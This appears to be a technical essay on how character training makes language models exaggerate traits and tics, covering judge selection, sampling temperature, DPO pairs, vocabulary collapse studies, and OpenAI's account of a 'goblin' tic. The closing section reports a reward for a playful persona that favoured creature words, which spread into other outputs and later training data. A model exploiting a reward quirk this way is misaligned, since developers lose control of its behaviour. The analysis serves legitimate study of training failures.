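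The two results concern different selection rules. Fu and colleagues select by the model's own confidence, which changes as the model learns. Qiao and colleagues select towards a fixed target, such as the typical patient in one hospital's records, and assume that the model starts close enough for selection to pull it there. They treat best-of-*n* selection towards a preferred ideal as another case of the same rule. For character data, their theorem fits a judge with an unchanging idea of the character better than one that favours whatever the current model finds likely.

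The papers also measure collapse differently. Fu and colleagues prove limits on error, while Qiao and colleagues define collapse as a loss of variance. These measures can give different results. For example, raising a bell curve's probabilities to the power 1 + *b* leaves its average unchanged but divides its variance by 1 + *b*. If the filter keeps the half of the samples in which the model is most confident, only 14% of the variance is left after one round. If each round instead adds the kept samples to a growing pool, as in Qiao and colleagues' set-up, the variance takes about ten rounds to fall that far. Checking only the average would not reveal the loss in either case.

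This shows that low error need not preserve variety, though it doesn't refute Fu and colleagues' theorem. A model could keep its facts and overall tone while coming to use the same few openings most of the time. Confidence filtering doesn't reliably improve calibration either. In a single-seed test by Sumit and colleagues, keeping the more confident half of each round's answers made overconfidence worse.

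An outside judge can add information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* concludes that retraining does not cause collapse when a person or a better model checks the synthetic data. A closely related model may not work as an outside judge. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failed code from its relative GPT-oss-120B as failed code from unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced this ratio for GPT-5's own code from 20 to about 4.

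## When over-use of an expression becomes an exaggerated trait

A filter that favours caring phrases can make a model express care in more of its replies, or express it more strongly in each one. Counting caring phrases detects only the first change. If a model writes "take care" in 30% of its replies before training and "please, please look after your precious self" in 30% afterwards, the count stays the same even though the expressions of care have become more intense.

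### A bell curve of intensity

Suppose a developer rates replies for how much care they show, and the ratings of plain samples follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Readers notice the care in replies rated above −0.5 and find it overdone in those rated above 2. At the start, readers notice care in 69% of replies and find it overdone in 2.3%.

Sampling at temperature *T* multiplies the variance by *T* and leaves the average unchanged, so at *T* = 0.7 the standard deviation shrinks to 0.84 of its original value. This makes noticeable care a little more common and overdone care rarer.

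A judge that keeps the most caring of four drafts has a different effect. The highest of four draws from a bell curve lies 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and such winners have only 0.70 of the original spread. If the next model learns a new bell curve with that average and spread, and the procedure repeats, the ratings change like this:

| Procedure | Average | Spread | Noticeable care | Overdone care |
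|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | 0 | 1 | 69% | 2.3% |
| Temperature 0.7, one round | 0 | 0.84 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.7, three rounds | 0 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.03% |
| Best of 4, one round | 1.03 | 0.70 | 99% | 8% |
| Best of 4, three rounds | 2.26 | 0.34 | 100% | 77% |
| Both, three rounds | 1.66 | 0.20 | 100% | 5% |

In this example, selection makes the trait more frequent and more intense, while low temperature only makes it more frequent. Low temperature also weakens selection, because the drafts are more alike and the judge has less to choose from.

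In the bell curve, each level of intensity is a single option, but a real sampler chooses tokens. If a gushing stock phrase is the most likely wording in some context, a low temperature will favour it.

### How far selection can push the average

Each round of best-of-4 moves the average by 1.03 times the current spread, and each spread is 0.70 of the one before. The total shift is therefore

$$1.03\,(1+0.70+0.70^2+\dots)=\frac{1.03}{1-0.70}\approx 3.4$$

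original standard deviations. With sampling at temperature 0.7 in every round, the total is about 2.1.

This ceiling exists only because the drafts become more and more alike, so anything that keeps them different removes it. Suppose new prompts add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 before each selection. The spread then settles at 0.42 instead of shrinking to zero, and the average keeps rising by 0.43 per round.

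The ceiling also depends on the model learning a bell curve. If it learned the exact distribution of the winners, six rounds of best-of-4 would be the same as picking the best of 4,096 drafts, which already lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the original average. The noisy choice rule of Ferbach and colleagues has no ceiling either. With a very large pool and a score that rises by 1 for each standard deviation of intensity, it raises the average by one standard deviation per round and leaves the spread unchanged. A judge that prefers a particular level of care, rather than as much as possible, would instead move the average to that level and keep it there.

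### One tic under all three pressures

A verbal tic is either present in a reply or absent, so its log-odds *L* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) are easier to work with than a rating. They are zero when the tic appears in half of all replies and negative when it appears in fewer. Sampling at temperature *T* multiplies them by 1/*T*. A judge that prefers familiar wording with strength *b* adds *bL*, and a judge that likes the tic for its own sake adds a constant *c*. One round gives

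$$L'=\left(\frac{1}{T}+b\right)L+c$$

This holds when the tic has one plain alternative, selection uses the noisy choice rule on a very large pool, and the model learns the selected text exactly.

The share stays the same from round to round only if *L* equals −*c*/(1/*T* + *b* − 1). At *T* = 0.7, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, that value is −1.17, which corresponds to a share of 24%. The tic's distance from this point, in log-odds, grows by a factor of 1.43 per round. A tic above 24% therefore spreads and a tic below it fades, even though the judge likes both equally:

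| Start | Temperature | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.7 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 1 | 29% | 53% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 30% | 1 | 41% | 66% | 84% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 33% | 44% | 68% |
| 60% | 1 | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 75% | 97% | 99.97% |

Low temperature counteracts the judge's preference for a tic when the tic appears in fewer than half of the replies. Below the tipping point of 24%, the temperature effect is stronger than the judge's preference, and the tic disappears. Between 24% and 50%, low temperature only slows the tic's growth, and above 50% it speeds it up. A tic that starts at 30% is less common at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1 for the first six rounds, but more common in the seventh.

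The tipping point is sensitive to the settings. At a temperature of 0.9, it drops from 24% to about 1%, so a developer who raises the temperature to get more varied text could let a rare quirk spread. Doubling *c* to 1 lowers the tipping point to 9%. A preference for familiar wording (*b* = 0.3) raises it to 33%, because the plain alternative is more familiar.

A constitution in the prompt can matter more than any of these. If it multiplies the odds of a caring opening by 13.5, as in the earlier example, and the developer includes it every round, the tipping point falls to about one unprompted reply in 19,000. Low temperature will hardly restrain a quirk that the constitution makes more likely every round, though it may hold back one unrelated to the character.

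Both models are illustrations that use invented ratings and invented values of *b* and *c*. Their conclusions depend on a judge that rates text higher the more strongly it shows the trait.

### Why a judge might reward intensity

If a judge is asked which reply shows more warmth, the more effusive one should always win, because the question sets no upper limit on warmth. According to Anthropic, Claude instead ranked its responses by how well they fitted its character. But a judge could still use the amount of visible warmth as a shortcut for fit.

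The closest evidence comes from simulated users, not assistants. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote users' chat messages in the voices of invented people, each with a background and a typing style. In one test, they added a writing style to each persona from existing collections and used these personas to rewrite real messages. Three judge models preferred the rewrites to the real messages, one of them by 67.6% to 17.6%. Doan and colleagues attribute this preference mainly to greetings, slang and emoji, which were several times more frequent in the rewrites than in real users' typing, and not to greater realism.

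Another comparison, on 800 prompts, varied how much the persona profile said about writing style. A judge found that the rewriter had adopted the persona's style in 5.5% of cases with a 13-word profile that didn't mention style, and in 69.2% with a detailed 280-word profile. But judges from outside the pipeline rated the rewrites from the detailed profiles somewhat less natural, as one would expect if judges of persona fit were rewarding conspicuous markers.

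Their attempts at a remedy also show a difference between how often quirks appear and how much style goes into one message. The rewriter was told to use a persona's quirks with a probability of 25% per message, and changing that probability had no consistent effect on overdone style. But limiting each message to two markers, such as one greeting and one emoji, closed the gap in naturalness and kept most of the gain in style.

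Judges that see one reply at a time also can't tell how often an expression recurs, only how intense it is in that reply. A filter that scores replies this way would pass the same caring sentence every time. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) reports that models trained without extended dialogues tended to copy template-like replies from their examples, and that such replies could still match the character's personality. The evaluation therefore included a diversity score, based on a judge reading 20 exchanges together.

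Surface style can also change how strong a trait appears. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), an instruction to write emotionally tended to raise the measured extraversion or agreeableness of models told to have that trait, but it lowered conscientiousness in ordinary chat. A judge may therefore favour emotional wording when rating warmth but not when rating diligence.

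Fine-tuning the judge on the character wouldn't necessarily help. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether language models could tell who was speaking in a dialogue, a basic skill for judging role-play, and concluded that they were not yet reliable enough. Fine-tuning them on role-play data did not improve them and sometimes made them worse.

None of these studies trained an assistant on the output of such a judge and then measured how intense its character became, so the claim that self-filtering makes traits more intense is an inference from how judges behave.

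### Caricature and overacting

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives a measurable definition of exaggeration for language models that answer as a member of some group, such as "a conservative" or "an 80-year-old". It calls a simulation a caricature if the answers exaggerate the group's defining features in a way that also makes the group easier to identify. A distinctive answer isn't necessarily a caricature, since real people in different groups may hold different opinions.

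They measured the two parts separately. For identifiability, they generated 100 answers for each persona and topic and trained a classifier to tell them from the answers of an unspecified "person". For exaggeration, they also had the model write as the persona without a topic. They defined a scale using the words that distinguish those texts from an unspecified person's answers on the topic. An answer scores 0 if it resembles the unspecified person's answer and 1 if it resembles the persona's writing without a topic.

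GPT-4's answers were identifiable for every persona. They were most exaggerated for nonbinary personas, personas of most non-white ethnicities and personas defined by political views, and on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. Exaggeration fell as Cheng and colleagues made the topics more specific. The simulated women had low exaggeration scores even though one enthused about her new vacuum cleaner, so the score misses some stereotypes.

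The ten reflection prompts in Open Character Training ask the model about its own beliefs, drives and purpose, so its character is the only topic. Cheng and colleagues use text of this kind to define the exaggerated end of their scale. Training on such text might teach the model to bring its character into answers about other topics, but their experiment didn't test this because it involved no training.

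More recent work describes overacting in stronger models. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had models play ordinary people in everyday scenes, with other models as the supporting cast and judges. In two case studies, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B stayed coherent but distorted the person by "over-amplifying one salient trait". One character, a bank clerk choosing a phone, was supposed to be hesitant, rational and interested in value for money, but GPT-5.1 had him worry mostly about how the phone would look at work. It also had the other character, a supermarket owner buying tyres, make a series of small, theatrical gestures with his keys and papers.

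GPT-5.1 nevertheless had the highest overall score of the models that Shi and colleagues evaluated, so a high score from the judges evidently doesn't rule out overacting. But these hand-picked cases can't show how common overacting is or whether the judges rewarded it.

### What preference pairs teach

Exaggeration can also come from how developers build training pairs, even when no judge chooses between the answers. In Open Character Training, a teacher model acting out the constitution wrote the preferred answers, and a student model without that instruction wrote the rejected ones. Two answers to a question about entropy, for example, may explain it equally well, so the markers of the character distinguish them much better than the explanation does.

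The most conspicuous markers best distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, even if they are rare. Suppose a mild expression of sympathy appears in 50% of the teacher's answers, which are the preferred ones, and 25% of the student's. It is twice as common in the preferred answers. If "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing" appears in 20% of the teacher's answers and 0.1% of the student's, it is 200 times as common, so it is a far better clue to which answer is preferred.

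The DPO loss turns this ratio into a reward. Let *t*(*y*) and *s*(*y*) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student write answer *y*. Across many pairs, answer *a* beats answer *b* in proportion to *t*(*a*)*s*(*b*), and loses to it in proportion to *t*(*b*)*s*(*a*). The loss is lowest when the difference in reward between the two answers equals the logarithm of that ratio, which makes the reward of an answer log(*t*(*y*)/*s*(*y*)), up to a constant. If the student is also the reference model, the ideal end point of training is

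$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;s(y)\left(\frac{t(y)}{s(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, the trained model would write exactly like the teacher. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio of the teacher's probabilities to the student's to the tenth power, so the trained model greatly exaggerates the differences between them. A phrase in 12% of the teacher's answers and 10% of the student's would appear in 46% of the trained model's. If the teacher's intensity ratings averaged one standard deviation above the student's, with the same spread, the trained model's would average ten standard deviations above the student's.

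The replies that Maiya and colleagues published are nowhere near this extreme, so real training must stop far short of this end point. They also limited the overshoot by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a small term that rewards reproducing the teacher's answers. The formula shows only the direction in which the pairs push the model. It applies equally to any teacher habit unrelated to the constitution, because the pairs contain no information about why an answer was preferred.

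Shi and colleagues built their pairs from judges' scores instead. They ranked pairs of performances of the same persona by the gap between the two scores and kept the 50 widest gaps, which gave 665 training pairs. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on these pairs raised a small Qwen model's average score to about 28% above its original level. If judges give higher scores to more intense performances, choosing the widest gaps would also select for intensity. The higher average doesn't show whether this happened, because scores could rise with or without more overacting.

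Some evidence goes against this worry. Maiya and colleagues had a judge model compare replies for coherence, given the desired traits. The judge preferred the fully trained models to models that only had the constitution in their prompt in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. It also preferred them to models under activation steering, a method that pushes a model's internal activity towards a persona while it writes. When asked about vaccines, a steered sarcastic model wrote a rant partly in capitals, whereas the trained one replied with ordinary sarcasm.

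Coherent replies can still exaggerate a trait, however, and the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher. The claim that trained characters are more realistic rests on anecdotes. Other results show that the characters became easier to recognise. When the original Llama model wrote the first reply in a conversation and a trained one wrote the second, a classifier's score for recognising the persona in the second reply was 0.79 out of 1 after distillation and 0.95 after the introspection stage. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the persona became more identifiable, which is necessary but not sufficient for caricature.

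One pair of published replies shows what a rise in intensity might look like. When the remorseful Llama model was asked to name five dinner guests from history, its reply after distillation contained two apologies. The reply after introspection had three, along with a worry that the guests wouldn't get along and a question about whether it should try again. This is one example, and the persona's constitution calls for constant apology.

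### When a strong trait is too strong

A trait can be called exaggerated only if we say what level it exceeds. Someone who trains a remorseful or sarcastic assistant presumably wants the trait to be obvious, so a pipeline that strengthens it may be working as intended.

The developer's own specification is the obvious standard, but it has to include how often and how strongly the trait should appear. "I care deeply about people" sets no limit that a model could exceed, so the developer needs something like "Show care in most conversations about health and in few about train times, in no more than one sentence." The developer also needs to write the specification before seeing the data, since it is easy to decide afterwards that the model's level of warmth was intended.

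Another possible standard is whether the expression is in proportion to the occasion. A rubric in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise as excessive when it is out of proportion to the user's contribution, such as calling someone a genius over a trivial task. The same test would work for other traits. Sympathy could be measured against the seriousness of the problem, and jokes against how much the user seems to want them. This standard doesn't require a target percentage, because a model that responds to a lost pen as it would to a bereavement is showing too much sympathy even if it rarely does so.

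A trait can also be too strong because it crowds out others, as when the bank clerk's concern for his image displaced his interest in value for money. A judge that scores only one trait can't detect this. For spoken role-play, *Speech-DRAME* (2025) separates fit to a type of character from realism of delivery and argues that neither can replace the other. Scoring character data on both would help a developer notice when selection improves fit to type but makes delivery less realistic.

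The rubric and the persona's constitution can set conflicting standards. One of Maiya and colleagues' personas is a sycophantic assistant that "heaps praise" and excuses mistakes. Its lavish praise for a weak essay is excessive by the rubric but correct by its constitution. Neither standard shows what caused the lavish praise. If plain samples from the same prompts are just as lavish, changing the temperature or the judge would not address the cause.

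## Which expressions spread and which disappear over repeated rounds

In the earlier examples, best-of-4 selection spread a tic from 5% of replies to 96% in three rounds, and a finite sample often lost a phrase that appears once in 10,000 replies. Rare expressions can disappear without the most common ones spreading. When GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own text, it lost rare words, and its most common word also became less common.

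### Four measures of variety

Common measures of variety differ in how much weight they give to common words:

- The number of distinct words counts every word that occurs in a text, whether it occurs once or a thousand times.
- Shannon entropy is the average surprise per word. A word with share *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits.
- Collision entropy depends on the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. It rises by one bit when that chance halves.
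- Min-entropy depends only on the commonest word and rises by one bit when that word's share halves.

All four belong to a single family, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

A larger α gives more weight to common words. Setting α to 0 gives the logarithm of the number of distinct words, and setting it to 2 gives collision entropy. Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1, and min-entropy is the limit as α approaches infinity.

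Take a text of 100 words in which "the" occurs 40 times, eight other words occur five times each and twenty words occur once. In a second text of 100 words, the twenty rare words are gone, "the" occurs 20 times and the other eight occur ten times each. The chance that two random draws match falls from 0.4² + 8 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.01², or 18.2%, to 0.2² + 8 × 0.1², or 12%. The last column of this table shows what happens if a sampler instead applies a temperature of 0.7 to the first text's word shares, which raises "the" to 66%:

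| Measure | First text | Rare words gone, "the" halved | First text at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 29 | 9 | 29 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 3.59 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| Collision entropy (bits) | 2.46 | 3.06 | 1.16 |
| Min-entropy (bits) | 1.32 | 2.32 | 0.60 |

Shannon entropy falls in both cases, even though "the" becomes much less dominant in one and much more dominant in the other. The number of distinct words doesn't reflect this change either. It stays at 29 in the last column because temperature never reduces a share to zero, although a short sample would miss some rare words.

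### Temperature and the commonest words

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured all four in GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In each of nine rounds, the model continued 256 short openings from five English books, then trained for two passes on only its continuations. Srivastava varied the temperature used to write the training text but measured every model with the same sampler (temperature 1, top-p 0.95), so the differences between the measurements come from the models. Each setting had five runs.

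These are the average changes after nine rounds without truncation of the training text. The last column compares the model's perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which it did not train on in these rounds, with the original value:

| Training temperature | Distinct words | Shannon entropy | Collision entropy | Min-entropy | Perplexity on *Persuasion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6 times |
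| 0.9 | −87% | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1 times |

At a temperature of 0.7, min-entropy, collision entropy, Shannon entropy and the number of distinct words all fell. The model lost most of its vocabulary, and its most common word became about 1.5 times as common. Srivastava estimated by interpolation that, as the temperature rose, the measures switched from falling to rising at 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for collision entropy, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for distinct words. Five new runs at each temperature changed the min-entropy estimate to 0.906 and the others by at most 0.003.

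A temperature of 1 lies between the outer two points, so the model lost words while the most common word became less dominant. In samples of 13,000 words, the trained model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, meaning the chance that two random words matched had almost halved.

This supports the link between low temperature and dominance. Within the series, a lower temperature always left the most common word more dominant, and at 0.7 the change went in the direction predicted by Marchi and colleagues' theorem. But it does not support the broader claim that self-training alone makes a model's favourite words more dominant. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists rising peak probability for frequent tokens and falling entropy among the observable signs of collapse. A developer who watched only for those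 signs would have missed the damage at a temperature of 1, where the model became much worse at predicting *Persuasion*.

The idealised models do not explain why dominance fell. If the model learned each round's distribution exactly, all three entropies would turn at a temperature of 1 and the set of possible words would never change. Finite samples should make two draws at that temperature slightly more likely to match, not less. Srivastava also ran a simulation with a table of word shares, adding a little probability to every word after each round. It reproduced the order of the outer two turning points, but its min-entropy turned at 0.993 instead of 0.927. Something about the network or its training must account for the remaining difference.

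Srivastava tested GPT-2's next-word predictions on human text after training at a temperature of 1. Their average Shannon entropy had risen by 0.75 bits, but the number of tokens with a probability above one in a million had dropped from 6,728 to 3,665. The predictions had become more even among likely tokens and had lost many unlikely ones. Repeated fitting does not obviously explain the rise in entropy, because Sumit and colleagues also trained for two passes on exact samples, and the entropy of their model's short answers fell.

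A model that uses fewer distinct words, but uses them more evenly, isn't necessarily damaged. Srivastava found both changes after fine-tuning GPT-2 on human text. The model used about 36% fewer distinct words and its min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits, but its perplexity on *Persuasion* dropped by 40%.

The turning points also depend on the set-up. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, all four points for GPT-2 were below 1, so exact sampling (temperature 1) increased every measure. In a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, they ranged from 0.94 to 1.02. None of the models that Srivastava trained repeatedly had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so a developer can't assume that 0.93 is a safe temperature for a modern assistant.

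### Function words and phrases

The fall in dominance at a temperature of 1 came from function words, which hold sentences together but reveal little about personality. The share of "the", for example, dropped from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words in the original model's text were all function words, and together they accounted for slightly more than the entire fall in the chance of a match.

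Whole phrases and words such as "lovely" matter more for character training. Srivastava removed the original text's fifty most common words from both texts and found that all four measures fell, even at a temperature of 1. The most common remaining word had a share about 1.6 times as large as before. This method somewhat favours that result, because it removed the words that were most common in the original text but could keep words that became very common later.

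The most common three-word phrase also became more common. At a temperature of 1, min-entropy for three-word phrases fell by 0.83 bits, which means the top phrase became about 1.8 times as common. For two-word phrases, min-entropy rose by 1.63 bits, so the top phrase became less common. Verbal tics are often several words long, so three-word phrases resemble them more than "the" does. However, the repeated phrases included loops such as "haydn haydn haydn", which look more like a small model breaking down than a stylistic habit growing stronger.

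Short samples can hide the loss of words. In samples of up to 1,000 words, GPT-2 used more distinct words after nine rounds at a temperature of 1 than it had at the start. On average, it used fewer once samples reached about 3,000 words, but all five runs showed both fewer distinct words and a less dominant favourite word only in samples of at least 8,000 words. The transcripts in Open Character Training average about 670 tokens. If a similar change happened there, a developer who read transcripts one at a time might conclude that the model's vocabulary had grown.

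### How truncation changes the result

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage to rare content. Top-p and similar settings cut off the tail of the distribution, where the rarest content lies, while low temperature only narrows it. A finite sample effectively cuts off the tail too.

Cutting the tail limits what more data can achieve. In a simplified model of learning by memorising, a learner gets an item right only if the item appeared in the training data. Suppose the item of rank *i* has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β above 1, as word frequencies roughly do. If the generated data contain nothing beyond rank *k*, the learner's error can never fall below the total probability of the missing items:

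$$\sum_{i>k}p_i\;\propto\;k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

With β = 1.5 and a cut at rank 10,000, the lowest possible error is just under 0.8%. Collecting ten times as much data from the same truncated sampler would not reduce it, and halving it would require moving the cut to rank 40,000. Truncation changes the scaling law, the rule that relates error to the amount of data, so that error first falls as data are added and then levels off. A finite sample also causes a cut, but a larger sample moves that cut outwards. The limit applies only to a learner that starts from nothing, unlike a fine-tuned language model.

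In Srivastava's experiments, truncation reduced vocabulary much more than exact sampling did. Across ten combinations of model, language and training method, nine rounds with a top-p of 0.8 removed between 59% and 92% of distinct words (or characters, in Chinese). Without truncation, the change ranged from a loss of 58% to a gain of 46%. Collision entropy was also lower with truncation in every paired run.

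Raising the temperature to compensate can give a false impression of recovery. With a top-p of 0.6, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity on *Persuasion* ended at 37 times its original value instead of 12 times.

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compares six ways of generating text for repeated training of GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on encyclopedia articles. The two non-random methods, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and beam search, led to the worst collapse. Among the random methods, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text. With exact sampling, GPT-2's text was varied at first, but after repeated training it had the worst perplexity of the random methods and read very differently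 from human writing.

In both studies, exact sampling preserved more variety than sharper sampling. Their results on quality differ, with exact sampling doing comparatively well on perplexity in Srivastava's runs. The studies used different texts and settings, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. Exact sampling avoids favouring likely wording, but it doesn't guarantee good text after many rounds.

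### Connectives and hedges against questions and passives

Word counts alone don't show which kinds of expression spread. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) tracked seventeen features of English over eleven generations (the original model and ten rounds of training). Liu used GPT-2 and four larger models from the Pythia and OPT families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

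In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained once on all of them, with no judge and no selection. The sampler used a temperature of 0.9, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 50, which keeps only the 50 most likely tokens, and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text.

In GPT-2, discourse connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Hedges such as "perhaps" and em dashes also rose, while question marks fell by 92%. The table gives the changes for other features, along with how often the original model used each one when it sampled at a temperature of 1 and when it always chose the likeliest token:

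| Feature in GPT-2's text | Change after ten rounds | Per 1,000 tokens, sampled | Per 1,000 tokens, likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | +126% | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Hedges | +44% | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| Em dashes | +29% | 2.42 | 0.00 |
| Exclamation marks | −99% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Parentheses | −57% | 7.27 | 8.11 |
| Passives | −56% | 5.56 | 13.24 |
| Subjunctives | −53% | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Liu attributes the pattern to structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs. A connective needs none, while a subjunctive such as "if she were here" needs several. Across the five models, how fast a feature declined had a correlation of 0.54 with its depth and 0.23 with its original frequency.

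The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37 and not statistically significant. In Pythia-1.4B, hedges nearly quadrupled and passives halved, as the hypothesis predicts, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%. All the prompts were declarative, which probably exaggerated the loss of questions.

As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 for the same number of rounds on fresh human text. The correlation with depth almost disappeared, at 0.04, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the overall pattern, though it might explain some of the smaller changes. Liu describes the features' rates of change in the control as near zero, but the largest was 0.046 per round on a logarithmic scale. Over ten rounds, that adds up to a change of more than a third, which is larger than the rise in em dashes.

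Selection can't explain the pattern, because the experiment didn't include any. Mode-seeking sampling, which favours likely wording, doesn't explain it well on its own either. The table shows that GPT-2's most likely wording contained almost no connectives and no em dashes, but more than twice as many passives as its sampled text. Mode-seeking sampling should therefore reduce connectives and increase passives, but in the experiment connectives increased and passives decreased.

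Liu's tests with other samplers support the same conclusion. After five rounds of exact sampling, features with no grammatical depth had fallen by about 11% on average, and features such as passives and questions by 26.5%. With a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, nearly all features declined. In the main experiment, connectives had already doubled by the fourth round, so the shorter tests were long enough to show a similar rise.

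Liu proposes that connectives and hedges depend on random variation in sampling and become more common once they enter the training text. But the group that includes them declined under exact sampling, which has the most random variation of these settings. The smaller loss of grammatically deeper features under exact sampling supports part of the hypothesis but doesn't explain why connectives rose.

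The repetition penalty may be responsible, since penalising words already used should favour kinds of expression that draw on many different words over kinds that reuse a few. Connectives come in many forms, and so do regular past-tense verbs, which rose by 80% in GPT-2. Irregular past-tense verbs, which include many of the most frequently repeated verbs, fell by 52%. Colons, which repeat a single mark, fell by 65%, and passives reuse the few forms of "to be". Em dashes do not fit this explanation, because they also repeat a single mark.

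The penalty seems to have had a strong effect, judging by the vocabulary figures. Liu's GPT-2 texts had 89 distinct words per 100 at the start and 98 at the end, so by then the model hardly repeated even "the" within a passage. Srivastava's GPT-2, sampled without a penalty, started at about 75 and reached 84 after nine rounds at a temperature of 1.

Srivastava also tested the penalty directly, in a small Qwen chat model trained with a top-p of 0.8. With a penalty of 1.1, collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits over nine rounds, even though the model lost 59% of its distinct words. Without the penalty, collision entropy fell by 1.18 bits and the model lost 86% of its distinct words. So a setting meant to prevent repetition within a text can change which words a model uses more often after training on that text. But Srivastava did not count connectives or passives, and Liu does not say whether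 the tests with other samplers kept the penalty.

Connectives and hedges are more like verbal tics than "the" is, since a hesitant or thoughtful character might well use "perhaps" too often. But Liu's models had no character to express, and their text drifted towards essays, where such words are common anyway. Repeating the main experiment without the penalty, but otherwise unchanged, would show how much of the rise in these words comes from self-training.

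## What has been seen in models trained for personality

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, a habit of filling metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures spread through several versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to personality training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published how often either word appeared, but a rare word can nearly triple in frequency without most users noticing.

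The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where the mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

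$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Some of this gap may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes answers and training reinforces those that score well. Codex compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

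OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To test whether the habit spread anyway, it tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It found frogs as well, but most mentions of them were relevant to the text.

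OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, that step could have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds without any change to the model. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress the habit. Users noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post by the academic Ethan Mollick from the day before the explanation, in which he guessed that without the instruction the model would "mention goblins a lot".

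### The evidence for each step of the loop

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps, and its evidence is much better for the first three than for the last two:

| Step | Published evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this | Direct |
| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | Answers with creature words tended to score higher in 76.2% of datasets | Measured, though not the size of the advantage |
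| The model uses the tic more often | OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt | Measured |
| Developers fine-tune a model on such answers | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Partial, with no count or breakdown by origin |
| Fine-tuning makes the tic more common still | GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did | Inferred |

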